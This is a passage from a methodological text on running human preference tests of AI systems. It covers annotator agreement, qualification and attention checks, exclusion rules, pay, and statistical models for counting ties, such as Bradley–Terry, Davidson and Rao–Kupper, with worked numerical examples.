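*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, compares the work of AI systems with that of human professionals in 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Experts in the same occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work and explained their choices. The experts needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each comparison took over an hour. With 220 tasks, three responses per task and three experts per response, testing one system takes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a year's work for one person.

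Two experts judging the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when one voted for a tie and the other picked a side. Agreement was highest for the weakest systems, and Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to those systems' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. Part of the higher agreement must be due to chance, because the agreement expected by chance is 50% for two evenly matched systems but 82% if one wins only 10% of the comparisons.

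*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports a similar figure. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, with raw agreement of 71.4% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Kappa ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation. Crowdworkers are unlikely to agree more than this on open-ended prompts.

Agreement also depends on which systems are in the test. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed much more when they compared only three systems of clearly different quality. Low agreement may therefore mean that the systems are close in quality, and it doesn't necessarily make the overall result unreliable. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts comparing research ideas agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly dropped a random half of the annotators,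 the new system rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from all annotators, because individual disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of votes. However, this check would not reveal a bias that all the experts share, since dropping half of them would leave it in place.

### Qualification and training

A qualification test shows whether candidates can do the task before the researcher pays for hundreds of their votes. For *HREF*, a benchmark of how well systems follow instructions, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 50 crowdworkers on ten pairs in which one response was clearly better. Candidates had to get at least nine right, and the researchers hired 16 of them. All 50 had a degree and an approval rating above 99% for earlier work, so a good record evidently can't replace a test.

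Requiring at least nine correct answers out of ten is a demanding standard. An annotator who guesses at random would pass about 1% of the time. One who gets 80% of clear pairs right would pass 38% of the time, and one who gets 95% right would pass 91% of the time.

Each test pair should have one output that hardly any careful person would dispute is better, such as a correct sum against a wrong one. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) instead had candidates score the summaries of 20 documents, and their scores had to correlate at 0.65 or more with an expert's on each of four qualities. Only 167 of 787 passed. A test like this selects for the expert's taste as well as for care. The study found that crowdworkers preferred human-written summaries to those of five AI systems. If the experts had the same preference, the test would have screened out many people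 who disagreed with them.

Training should come next. In *PRIMEAPE*, the annotation lead checked five practice examples from each person before giving them access to the real work, and gave feedback throughout. Feedback is most useful on the rules, such as when to vote for a tie or how to check a claim. When a practice pair depends on taste, the trainer should say that either answer is acceptable.

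Showing annotators their colleagues' votes is riskier. Among the SummEval experts, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's earlier scores. Some may have corrected real mistakes and others may have followed the majority, but either way their second-round scores were no longer independent.

### Workload, pay and time

The 16 annotators in *HREF* cast 7,008 votes at an average of three minutes each, which comes to about 438 votes and 22 hours per person. Limiting each person's share of the votes reduces the effect of one annotator's habits on the result. Suppose one person always chooses system A and everyone else is evenly split. A wins 67% of the votes if that person casts a third of them, but only 52.5% if that person is limited to 5%. Shorter sessions reduce tiredness, especially when responses are long.

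Lyu and colleagues paid annotators $16 an hour, and *PRIMEAPE* paid about $25. If the platform pays per task, the researcher can time a pilot and calculate the price from an hourly rate. At $16 an hour, a pair that takes three minutes should pay $0.80. Longer pairs should pay more, because a flat price rewards people for rushing through them. Researchers should also pay candidates for the qualification test, including those who fail.

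Here is a plan for 300 pairs with three votes each:

- Fifteen annotators cast 60 votes each, or 6.7% of the total.
- Each of them also judges ten check pairs and five repeated pairs, which makes 75.
- At three minutes per pair, the work takes 3 hours 45 minutes, in four sessions of just under an hour.
- At $16 an hour, wages for all fifteen come to $900, plus the platform's fees and the cost of recruiting and training.

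The software should record the time spent on every pair. Someone who votes ten seconds after opening two 250-word responses would need to read 50 words a second to finish both. A single fast vote may be legitimate, for example when one response is an obvious refusal, but a median of ten seconds is strong evidence that the annotator isn't reading the responses. Long times are harder to interpret because people take breaks with the page open.

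### What each check can catch

Checks hidden among the ordinary pairs catch different kinds of carelessness. The table shows how often various annotators would pass, assuming the correct response is on the left in half of the checks and is the longer one in half.

| Annotator's behaviour | Obvious answer | Response to the wrong prompt | Same pair repeated | Same pair, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
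| Picks a response at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Always votes tie | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reads the responses but not the prompt | Nearly 100% | About 50% | High | High |
| Reads carefully but has unusual tastes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | High | High |

A plain repeat is a poor check on its own, because someone who always clicks the left button passes it. Swapping the sides exposes that habit. Only the wrong-prompt check, which Hosking and colleagues used, shows whether people read the prompt. None of the four checks separates careful annotators with unusual tastes from those with ordinary ones, which is an advantage.

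Giving a different answer when a pair is repeated is weaker evidence of carelessness than failing a check that has a right answer. Sincere people change their minds when two outputs are close in quality, as the three-day retest of ChatGPT users showed. Researchers should repeat pairs with a large difference in quality and allow some inconsistency even on those.

The number of checks matters as much as the kind. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three checks in every 30 posts and excluded the work of anyone who failed two of them. In a test with only two possible answers, that rule would catch someone clicking at random only half the time. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, a random clicker would pass about 5% of the time, and a careful annotator who gets 95% of checks right would fail about 1% of the time.

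Checks can also resemble the real task. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a preference test of advertisements inside chatbot answers, asked annotators which version placed the advertisement earlier. This question has a right answer that annotators can find only by reading both versions, whereas following an instruction to "choose B here" only shows that they read that line.

Annotators may also ask a chatbot to choose for them, in which case the test measures the chatbot's preferences. Comparing an annotator's votes with other people's is unlikely to reveal this. In *HREF*, a human annotator matched the most common answer of three others 67.0% of the time, and an automated judge, Llama 3.1 70B, matched people almost as often, at 66.2%. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* forbade the use of AI, blocked browser agents and flagged people who selected and copied text. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*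 (2025), a large preference dataset, required written reasons for 28% of votes. The researchers looked for reasons that were pasted or seemed AI-written, and removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed various checks. These measures will not detect someone who describes the pair to a chatbot on a separate phone.

### How much careless and hostile votes matter

Public rankings have fewer safeguards, because anyone can vote. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) took about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and treated the resulting ranking of 64 systems as correct. They then replaced some of the votes and followed three systems. With 10% random votes, one system rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. Each of the three rose at least four places when 10% of votes deliberately favoured it.

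Changes in rank exaggerate the damage from careless votes, because a small change in score can move a system past several close rivals. The three systems also had few votes each, since together they appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons. In a test of two systems, suppose A would win 60% of careful votes. If 10% of all votes are random, A wins 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50%, or 59%. If 10% are hostile votes for B, A wins only 54%. Careless votes therefore make a real difference look smaller, and hostile votes can even reverse a narrow lead. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

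Researchers who recruit their own annotators can prevent most hostile voting by turning away anyone with a stake in either system. Arena can't do this, so it uses bot detection, limits on votes per network address and checks for visitors with abnormal voting patterns. In October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal got an automated script past the bot detection. The script cast only ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

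### Carelessness or honest dissent

Zhao, Rush and Goyal found that conscientious annotators can disagree as much as careless ones, so disagreement with others is not a reliable sign of carelessness. They asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and received help from the researchers, but their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from only about −0.12 to 0.27 across the qualities and systems compared.

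Removing annotators who disagree with the majority also raises agreement automatically, even if they were careful. Suppose ten careful annotators judge 100 pairs, and system A wrote the longer response in 75 of them. Seven annotators always prefer the longer response and three always prefer the shorter one. A wins 60% of the votes, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.03. If the researcher removes the three who prefer shorter responses, kappa rises to 1.00 and A's win rate rises to 75%, but the results now exclude the preferences of three in ten annotators.

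In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested such filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had already identified the careless annotators. They tried three ways of scoring reliability from people's answers, including average agreement with others. One dataset contains 123 people's judgements of whether chatbot conversations were harmful, and the other contains 207 crowdworkers' opinions about their working conditions. On the opinion survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harm dataset, two of the methods helped, but worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators. In both datasets, removing more than about 5% tended to pull the average answers away from those of the genuine annotators.

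The filters failed partly because they rely on careless people answering at random. Most of the careless annotators had answer patterns similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer can score well on agreement. The datasets contained ratings and survey answers, so the results may differ for preference tests. In those tests, annotators who always click the same side are easy to spot when the sides are balanced.

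Researchers still use these filters, sometimes repeating them until agreement reaches a target. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of how long everyday events last, repeatedly filtered out unreliable annotators until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6. This is easier to defend for questions with right answers than for preferences, but an alpha reached this way isn't evidence of quality. Liu and colleagues excluded annotators whose scores correlated below 0.60 with the others' and reported alphas of 0.70 to 0.84 for the rest. Casu and colleagues left out one dissenting annotator of six, but they also checked their automated judges against all six.

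In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German comments about immigration, the researchers excluded one annotator for getting only two of three attention checks right. This rule is clear but too strict for so few checks, since someone who gets 95% of them right would fail it 14% of the time. The researchers also excluded an annotator who passed the checks but barely agreed with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively, with an average kappa of 0.13. This annotator may have misunderstood the question or had a different idea of what counts as negative. Asking for reasons on a few of the disputed comments could have helped to tell which.

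Statistical models may eventually help with such cases. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes one that, in simulations, could separate systematic disagreement between groups of annotators from careless answers. But it struggled when too few people from the minority group judged an item, as is usual in a test with three votes per pair.

### Exclusion rules to fix beforehand

Low agreement should prompt a closer look at an annotator's work and should not be a reason for exclusion. The actual rules should not refer to which system the annotator preferred, and the researcher should write them down before seeing any votes. For the 15-person plan above, they could be:

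- Exclude anyone who gets three or more of the ten check pairs wrong.
- Exclude anyone whose median time is too short to read the responses, with the minimum set from a pilot.
- Exclude anyone who picks the same side in at least 35 of the first 40 decisive votes, if the sides are balanced. Someone with no habit of favouring a side would practically never do this.
- Exclude anyone who pastes the same reason into unrelated pairs or admits to using AI to vote.

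Under these rules, the researcher keeps an annotator who agrees with colleagues only half the time but passes all ten checks and takes three minutes per pair. The check pairs should use responses from a third system, so that a preference for either system in the test doesn't affect whether an annotator passes. When an annotator breaks a rule, the researcher should remove all of that person's votes, not just the suspicious ones, and have a new annotator judge the same pairs.

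*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows a good way to handle problems that exclusion rules didn't anticipate. The researchers registered their rules in advance, including a maximum time of 48 minutes, and removed one person for exceeding it. They were also suspicious of people who gave the same answer to all 20 texts, but no registered rule covered this, so they kept those people in the main analysis and ran it again without them.

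A report on a preference test should give the number of people each exclusion rule removed, and the agreement coefficient and win rate before and after the exclusions. If the win rate goes from 57% to 58%, the exclusions hardly matter, but if it goes from 51% to 57%, most of the lead depends on who was excluded.

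## Counting ties in the result

Suppose 300 people each compare a response from system A with one from system B. A gets 120 votes, B gets 90, and the other 90 are ties. A report could give A's result as 40%, 55%, 57% or 70%, depending on how the researchers count the ties. The votes in this example are independent because each person judges a different pair. In most real tests, several votes share a pair or an annotator, so the analysis needs a further correction.

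### What each figure means

| Figure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate without ties | 120/210 | 57.1% | When people have a preference, how often is it for A? |
| Win rate with ties as half-wins | (120 + 45)/300 | 55.0% | How often would A win if a coin toss settled every tie? |
| Net preference | (120 − 90)/300 | +10 points | How much larger is the share who prefer A than the share who prefer B? |
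| Wins as a share of all votes | 120/300 | 40.0% | How often do people prefer A? |
| Wins plus ties | 210/300 | 70.0% | How often do people like A at least as much as B? |

The last two figures are easy to misread on their own. A's 40% win rate looks like a loss, and its 70% win-or-tie rate looks like a large lead unless the reader also knows that B wins or ties 60% of the time.

The half-win rate and net preference contain the same information, because the half-win rate is always 50% plus half the net preference. The win rate without ties, however, doesn't depend on the number of ties. If A and B had the same 120 and 90 wins but 900 ties, A would still win 57.1% of decisive votes, but its net preference would fall to 2.7 points.

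Medical researchers have the same problem when they pair treated patients with untreated ones and record which patient did better. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* describes a trial with 11,348 wins for the treatment, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The ratio of wins to losses is 1.48, but counting half of the ties for each side lowers it to 1.28. The article says that ignoring the ties markedly overestimates the effect. That claim is too strong, because 1.48 is correct for the pairs that were not tied, but a reader who saw only that number could easily expect too much from the treatment.

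*The win ratio in cardiology trials* recommends reporting net preference, which it calls the win difference, alongside the ratio. In one example, 75.6% of the pairs were ties because most patients in both groups survived without being hospitalized for heart failure. The treatment won about 54% of the remaining pairs, but the win difference was only 1.9 percentage points.

A report should therefore print all three counts, because readers can calculate every figure in the table from "120 wins, 90 losses, 90 ties" but can't recover the counts from "55%". *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, prints the wins, losses and ties under each win rate. If the test has a "both bad" or "cannot judge" button, the report should count those votes separately. "Cannot judge" votes should not count as half-wins, because the annotator has not said that the responses are equally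 good.

### The sign test and the half-vote trap

The sign test from the CEM example has a simple approximation for larger samples:

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

Here z is the number of standard errors between the result and an even split. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. For A and B, z is 30/√210, or 2.07, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. The formula gives p-values that are too low for small samples. For the 8–2 split among ten annotators, it gives 0.06, while the exact calculation gives 0.11.

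The test leaves out ties because they don't favour either system. If people are equally likely to prefer A or B, the remaining votes should split like coin tosses, whether there are 90 ties or 900. More ties make the lead a smaller share of all comparisons, but they don't change the evidence about which system is ahead.

Researchers who count ties as half-wins can reach the same conclusion if they calculate the standard error correctly. Each vote now has a score of 1, ½ or 0, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is:

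(120 × 1² + 90 × 0.5² + 90 × 0²)/300 − 0.55² = 0.1725

The standard error is √(0.1725/300), or 2.4 percentage points. A's lead over 50% is 5 points, so z is 2.09. The sign test gives 2.07 because it calculates the variance as if the systems were equally popular. Using the same assumption here would also give 2.07.

The common mistake is to treat 55% as 165 wins out of 300 and use the formula for votes with only two outcomes. The standard error then rises to 2.9 points, z falls to 1.73, and the p-value of 0.08 is no longer significant. The standard error rises because the formula assumes that every score is 0 or 1, as far from the middle as possible, when 90 of the scores are exactly in the middle.

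This mistake multiplies z by √(1 − tie rate), which makes it too small. With 30% ties, z is reduced by about a sixth, and with the 72% tie rate for truthfulness in *PRIMEAPE* it would be reduced by almost half. A ranking can have the same error if software fits half-votes as ordinary wins and losses. Bootstrapping avoids the error because it repeatedly draws a new sample from the original votes, including ties, and recalculates the result each time. *ORAV* did this 2,000 times, drawing whole test items.

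### Do ties really raise the number of votes needed?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied how many votes a test needs for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The main analysis drops ties, and an appendix checks whether this choice matters. For one of the closer comparisons on Chatbot Arena, at the tenth percentile of preference margins, the results were:

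| Treatment of ties | Margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.133 | 186 |
| Counted as half-wins | 0.105 | 300 |
| Counted against the first-listed system | 0.093 | 385 |

Lee concludes that including ties makes differences harder to detect. The rise from 186 to 300 comes mostly from the mistake described above rather than from the use of half-votes.

The planning formula in the paper divides a constant by the square of the margin. The half-vote margin is 0.105/0.133, or 79%, of the original, and (1/0.79)² is about 1.6, which is also the ratio of 300 to 186. So the whole increase comes from the smaller margin, and the formula makes no allowance for the smaller variance of half-votes. (The constant printed in the paper, 2.63, would give 149 and 239 votes. The appendix seems to use one near 3.3, but this doesn't affect the ratio.)

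Counting each tie as half a vote for each side multiplies the margin by the share of decisive votes, so a fall in the margin to 79% of its former value implies that about 21% of votes were ties. The variance also falls to about 79%. With that correction, the half-vote method needs about 237 votes instead of 300.

The remaining gap between 186 and 237 exists because only the larger figure includes ties. When 21% of people choose a tie, a researcher has to collect 186/0.79, or about 236, votes to get 186 decisive ones, so the two methods need practically the same number of annotators. Of the 114 extra votes in the paper, about 63 come from the variance formula and 51 are ties, which a researcher would have to collect even if they later dropped them.

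These figures are approximate, because the comparison at the tenth percentile may differ between the two methods. But a tie rate of 21% is realistic. Lee found a median tie rate of 21.1% among comparisons with margins of 0.1 or less, and 11.4% among all comparisons with enough votes.

The bottom row is harder to interpret because counting ties against the first-listed system shrinks its lead if it was ahead but widens the gap if it was behind. The average effect depends partly on which system was listed first in each comparison, so 385 isn't really a worst case.

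### The Bradley–Terry model

For two systems, the counts and a sign test are usually enough. With more systems, researchers often want to place them all on one scale, and most use the Bradley–Terry model, the one behind Arena's style adjustment. Without the style term, and with each system's strength written as π (β is its logarithm), the formula is:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A system twice as strong as another should win two thirds of the votes between them. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the expected vote shares. Rankings usually convert strengths to points, with a tenfold ratio equal to a difference of 400 points.

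The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent ties, so researchers have to remove them or convert them to wins. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three common ways: drop the tie, give each side half a win, or give each side a full win. In the example, these methods produce strength ratios of 1.33, 1.22 and 1.17. The full-win method is hard to justify for human votes because it gives each tie twice the weight of a preference.

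Rankings of language models commonly count a tie as half a win for each side. *RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena's method, does this for both ties and both-bad votes. On its scale, a system 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of the votes between them, including half of the ties, if their responses have the same style. If 30% of the votes were ties, the stronger system would win 49% of all votes and lose 21%, so it would win 70% of the decisive votes. The 64% figure is therefore lower than the rate at which people with a preference would choose the stronger system.

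### Two models with a place for ties

The two classical extensions of Bradley–Terry add one number that controls how common ties are. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson proposed these probabilities:

- P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))
- P(B wins) = π_B / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))
- P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

The square root is the geometric mean of the two strengths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) quotes Davidson's reasoning that the probability of a tie should "be proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of preference". This makes ties most likely between equally strong systems. If ν is 0, there are no ties and the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

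The example is easy to fit by hand. Dividing the first formula by the second gives π_A/π_B, which must equal 120/90, or 1.33, so if we set π_B to 1, π_A is 1.33. There were as many ties as wins for B, so ν√1.33 must equal 1, and ν is 0.87. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, equally strong systems tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), which here is 30%.

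P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper had proposed a different model in 1967. An annotator picks a side only if the difference seems larger than a threshold, much like the simple threshold model of ties described earlier. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) writes it as follows, with κ for the threshold:

- P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + κπ_B)
- P(B wins) = π_B / (κπ_A + π_B)
- P(tie) = the remaining probability

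If κ is 1, there are no ties. Larger values mean that annotators need to see a bigger difference before they choose.

We can fit this model by comparing each system's wins with all the other votes. A won 120 votes and did not win 180, so π_A/(κπ_B) is 120/180, or 0.67. B won 90 and did not win 210, so κπ_A/π_B is 210/90, or 2.33. Multiplying the two gives (π_A/π_B)² = 1.56, so the strength ratio is 1.25. Dividing the second by the first gives κ² = 3.5, so κ is 1.87.

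Both models reproduce the 120, 90 and 90 votes exactly, so the votes can't show which is right. Their strength ratios differ because the models imply different things about the people who voted for a tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) shows that Davidson's model works in two steps. The first determines whether the vote is a tie, and the second applies the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula to the decisive votes. For two systems, the strength ratio is therefore the same as if the ties had been dropped. The Rao–Kupper model can't be split this way, because the same perceived difference determines both whether annotators pick a side and which side they pick.

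Setting the tie parameter to its no-ties value shows what each model predicts for a forced choice:

| Method | Strength ratio | Lead in points | Split of the 90 ties in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, or ties dropped | 1.33 | 50 | 51 for A, 39 for B |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.25 | 38 | 47 for A, 43 for B |
| Bradley–Terry with half-wins | 1.22 | 35 | 45 for A, 45 for B |

Researchers can test these predictions by asking everyone who votes for a tie which response they would choose if they had to. Ninety answers would be too few, because the standard error of the number choosing A is almost 5.

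### Which model suits the votes

The best model depends on why people vote for a tie. The table shows what happens to each strength ratio when ties become more common for each of two reasons.

| Situation | A wins | B wins | Ties | Davidson | Rao–Kupper | Half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 120 | 90 | 90 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Annotators require a larger difference | 71 | 50 | 179 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
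| 210 very easy prompts added, all ties | 120 | 90 | 300 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.13 |

In the second row, annotators perceive the responses as before but are more reluctant to choose one. The Rao–Kupper ratio stays the same because the extra ties raise the model's estimated threshold instead. Davidson's ratio rises, as the win rate without ties did in the earlier threshold example.

In the third row, the researchers add questions such as the capital of France, which both systems answer correctly. A is no better or worse on the original prompts, and Davidson's ratio correctly stays the same. The other two ratios fall because the new ties count as evidence that the systems are closer. Half-wins dilute the lead in both cases. This is reasonable for predicting an average result over these prompts and annotators, but not for measuring the systems' relative strength.

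Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, argues that draws in chess should count as evidence of similar strength. Suppose one player beats another 48–24 with no draws, while a second match ends 32–8 with 32 draws. Both scores are 48–24 if each draw counts as half a win, but Davidson's model rates the winner twice as strong as the loser in the first match and four times as strong in the second. Edwards considers this undesirable and proposes estimating the strengths first and the tendency to draw afterwards, so that draws don't distort the strengths. This is consistent with an older chess method that counts each draw as half a win.

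The argument is more convincing for chess than for chatbots. If a chess player can't beat an opponent in 32 games, that is evidence about both players' ability, but a tie between chatbots may only mean that the prompt was easy, as Tang and colleagues' study of Arena draws suggested. Davidson's is therefore the better choice for someone who has to pick a single statistical model for a chatbot test with many easy prompts.

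The models also differ in how quickly ties should become rarer as the gap in strength between two systems grows. With the values fitted above, both predict 30% ties between equal systems. If one system is three times as strong as the other, Davidson's model predicts 27% and Rao–Kupper 23%. At nine times the strength, the predictions are 21% and 12%. Only a test with more than two systems of different quality can show which pattern fits better.

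### Rankings of many systems

A single tie parameter may be too simple for a large ranking. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli and colleagues, 2024) points out that in both the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models, ties become more likely as the gap in strength narrows. With one tie parameter for the whole ranking, these models predict the same tie rate for any two pairs of systems with the same gap. But two versions of the same system probably tie more often than two unrelated systems with the same gap, because their responses are more alike. A separate tie parameter for each pair would allow for this, but 30 systems make 435 pairs, and estimating that many parameters would take a great many votes.

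The choice of method may make no difference to the ranking. In *ORAV*, the order of systems was the same under Davidson, Rao–Kupper and half-win Bradley–Terry, even when the researchers changed which test items and ties they counted. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also ranks language models with both half-wins and Davidson's model. This check takes little effort, and any team with several systems could do the same.

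A model designed for ties doesn't always fit the data better than simpler ways of counting them. In the 2022 study of machine-learning algorithms, Davidson's model unexpectedly fitted significantly worse. The study compared algorithms' results on datasets, not human votes, so it is weak evidence about preference tests, but it is a good reason to check the fit.

Ties can also depend on the prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict how each of 130 systems would do on a given prompt. One version uses the Rao–Kupper model with a separate tie parameter for each prompt, so it can predict many ties for "What is the capital of France?" and few for a request for a poem, without treating the systems as more evenly matched on the first.

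Frick and colleagues also developed a "grounded" version for both-bad votes. It includes an imaginary bad system with a fixed strength of 1, and the probability of a both-bad vote is:

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + π_A + π_B)

In the grounded model, if both systems have a strength of 1, a third of the votes should be "both bad". If both have a strength of 4, the share falls to a ninth. The model can therefore distinguish two good systems from two poor ones, as long as annotators' standards stay the same. Ordinary Bradley–Terry can't, because multiplying every strength by four doesn't change its predictions. The rise in both-bad votes on Arena between 2023 and 2024 suggests that annotators' standards do change, so strengths estimated a year apart may not be comparable.

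### When the method can change the conclusion

In a test of two systems, all the usual methods of counting ties put the same system ahead. If A has more wins than losses, its win rate is above 50% whether ties are dropped or counted as half a win, its net preference is positive, and its strength ratio is above 1 in both tie models. With the correct variance, the methods also agree closely on whether the lead is significant.

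The conclusion can still change if the researcher gives all the ties to one side. A has 40% of the votes if ties count against it and 70% if they count in its favour. A company might reasonably count ties against a new system because switching is expensive, but it should then compare the 40% with a target chosen for that purpose, not with 50%. The counting method can also decide whether A meets a fixed target. If a team has agreed to switch when A's win rate reaches 56%, A passes if ties are left out but fails if they count as half-wins, so the team should choose the method before it sees the votes.

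Rankings of three or more systems can change order when some comparisons have many more ties than others. Suppose each pair of systems gets 100 votes:

| Comparison | First system wins | Second system wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vs. C | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| B vs. C | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| A vs. B | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Against C, A wins 75% of decisive votes and B wins 65%. Counting each tie as half a win lowers A's rate to 60% and leaves B's at 65%. A and B are even against each other. A Bradley–Terry model fitted without the ties ranks A first, 23 points ahead of B. When ties count as half-wins, B leads A by 12 points.

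Davidson's model also ranks B first, although with only two systems it gives the same ratio as dropping the ties. Firth and colleagues explain that when every pair of systems has the same number of comparisons, the order under Davidson's model always matches a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Here A has 220 points and B has 230. The model has only one tie parameter for all three pairs, so it can fit the many ties between A and C only by rating those two systems closer together.

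Whether A or B should rank first depends on why A and C tied so often. If the A–C comparison had easier prompts, the half-win ranking is unfair to A. Using the same prompts for every comparison rules this out, and using similar annotators prevents the same unfairness from arising because some annotators call ties more readily than others. If the order still depends on how the researcher counts ties, the report should give both rankings.

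## How annotators differ, and whose preference the result represents

If system A wins 55% of the votes, every annotator may lean slightly towards A, or 55% of them may always choose A and the rest always choose B. Most people would be content with either system in the first case, but in the second, deploying A would regularly give nearly half of them the response they like less. The win rate is the same in both cases, so researchers also need to know how the annotators differ.

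| Difference | Example | Typical sign in the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to call a tie | One person ties 5 of 40 pairs, another 20 | Tie rates differ, but people who pick a side mostly agree |
| Taste | One person likes warm replies, another brisk ones | Someone favours the same system throughout the test |
| Weight given to each aspect | Two people agree that A is clearer and B more accurate, but choose differently overall | Similar aspect votes, different overall votes |
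| Skill | A doctor notices a wrong dose that a student misses | Different results on pairs with a known right answer |
| Social group | Older people prefer one system, younger people another | Win rates differ between groups by more than chance |

A difference between social groups usually comes from one of the other four. For example, older people may have different tastes or know more about the topic.

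Statistical models can estimate some of these differences if each person casts enough votes. The model in *iSplit LBI* (2019) gives each person their own score for each item and their own threshold for calling a tie. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgements on mental healthcare, gives each annotator a slope between 0.5 and 2 that controls how closely their votes follow the difference between two options. In a simple model of this kind, if two options' scores differ by 1, an annotator with a slope of 2 picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, and one with a slope of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A low slope doesn't necessarily mean a lack of skill, because someone whose taste differs from the majority's would also get one.

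### What pairing removes and what it leaves

An annotator's score for a response has several parts:

score = the system's average quality + the annotator's leniency + the annotator's taste for that system + everything else

When one person compares two responses, their leniency applies equally to both, so a harsh annotator and a lenient one can cast the same vote. But taste still affects the vote. If an annotator likes headings and only system A uses them, that annotator will tend to favour A throughout the test. Adding annotators will average this out, but adding pairs won't, because the same taste affects all of them.

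In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of emotional writing in several languages, three people rated eight systems on 290 items. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. A pairwise test would have removed these differences in leniency, but the raters also preferred different systems. The study's analysis of variance implies that these individual preferences had a standard deviation of about 0.26 points, more than twice the spread of the systems' average scores (0.12). With three other raters, a different system could easily have come first.

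Pairing may help in other ways too. In the study of Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues found higher agreement with comparisons than with ratings in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and aspect, and the gains tended to be larger on subjective aspects such as artistic conception. They measured agreement by comparing how people ranked the paintings, and someone who is equally harsh on every painting still ranks them in the same order, so the gain must have another cause. Perhaps people's standards drift less when they see both paintings at once.

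### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a few annotators differed. The researchers tested whether people prefer stories by reasoning systems, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. For each of 20 story ideas, they made three pairs of roughly 500-word stories. Two pairs compared OpenAI's GPT-5, at different reasoning settings, with the older GPT-4o. The third compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training.

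Seven English and psychology students, chosen from 70 applicants, read all 60 pairs without knowing which system wrote each story. They made six forced choices per pair, one on each of five aspects and one overall. The reasoning system won 55.2% of the overall votes. GPT-5 won 60.0% and 62.9% at its two settings, and DeepSeek-R1 won 42.9%, but none of these three results was significant once the analysis allowed for differences between pairs and between annotators.

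| Question | Krippendorff's alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.037 | 52.5% |
| Emotion provocation | 0.082 | 54.1% |
| Empathy | 0.186 | 59.2% |
| Engagement | 0.061 | 53.3% |
| Narrative complexity | 0.018 | 52.1% |
| Overall preference | 0.038 | 51.9% |

Alpha averaged 0.070, so the annotators agreed barely more than they would have by chance. Individual annotators preferred the reasoning system in anywhere from 36.7% to 80% of pairs. If all seven had shared the same 55% preference, each person's result would have had a standard error of about 6 points. The highest result is almost four standard errors above the average and the lowest almost three below it, so the annotators did favour different systems.

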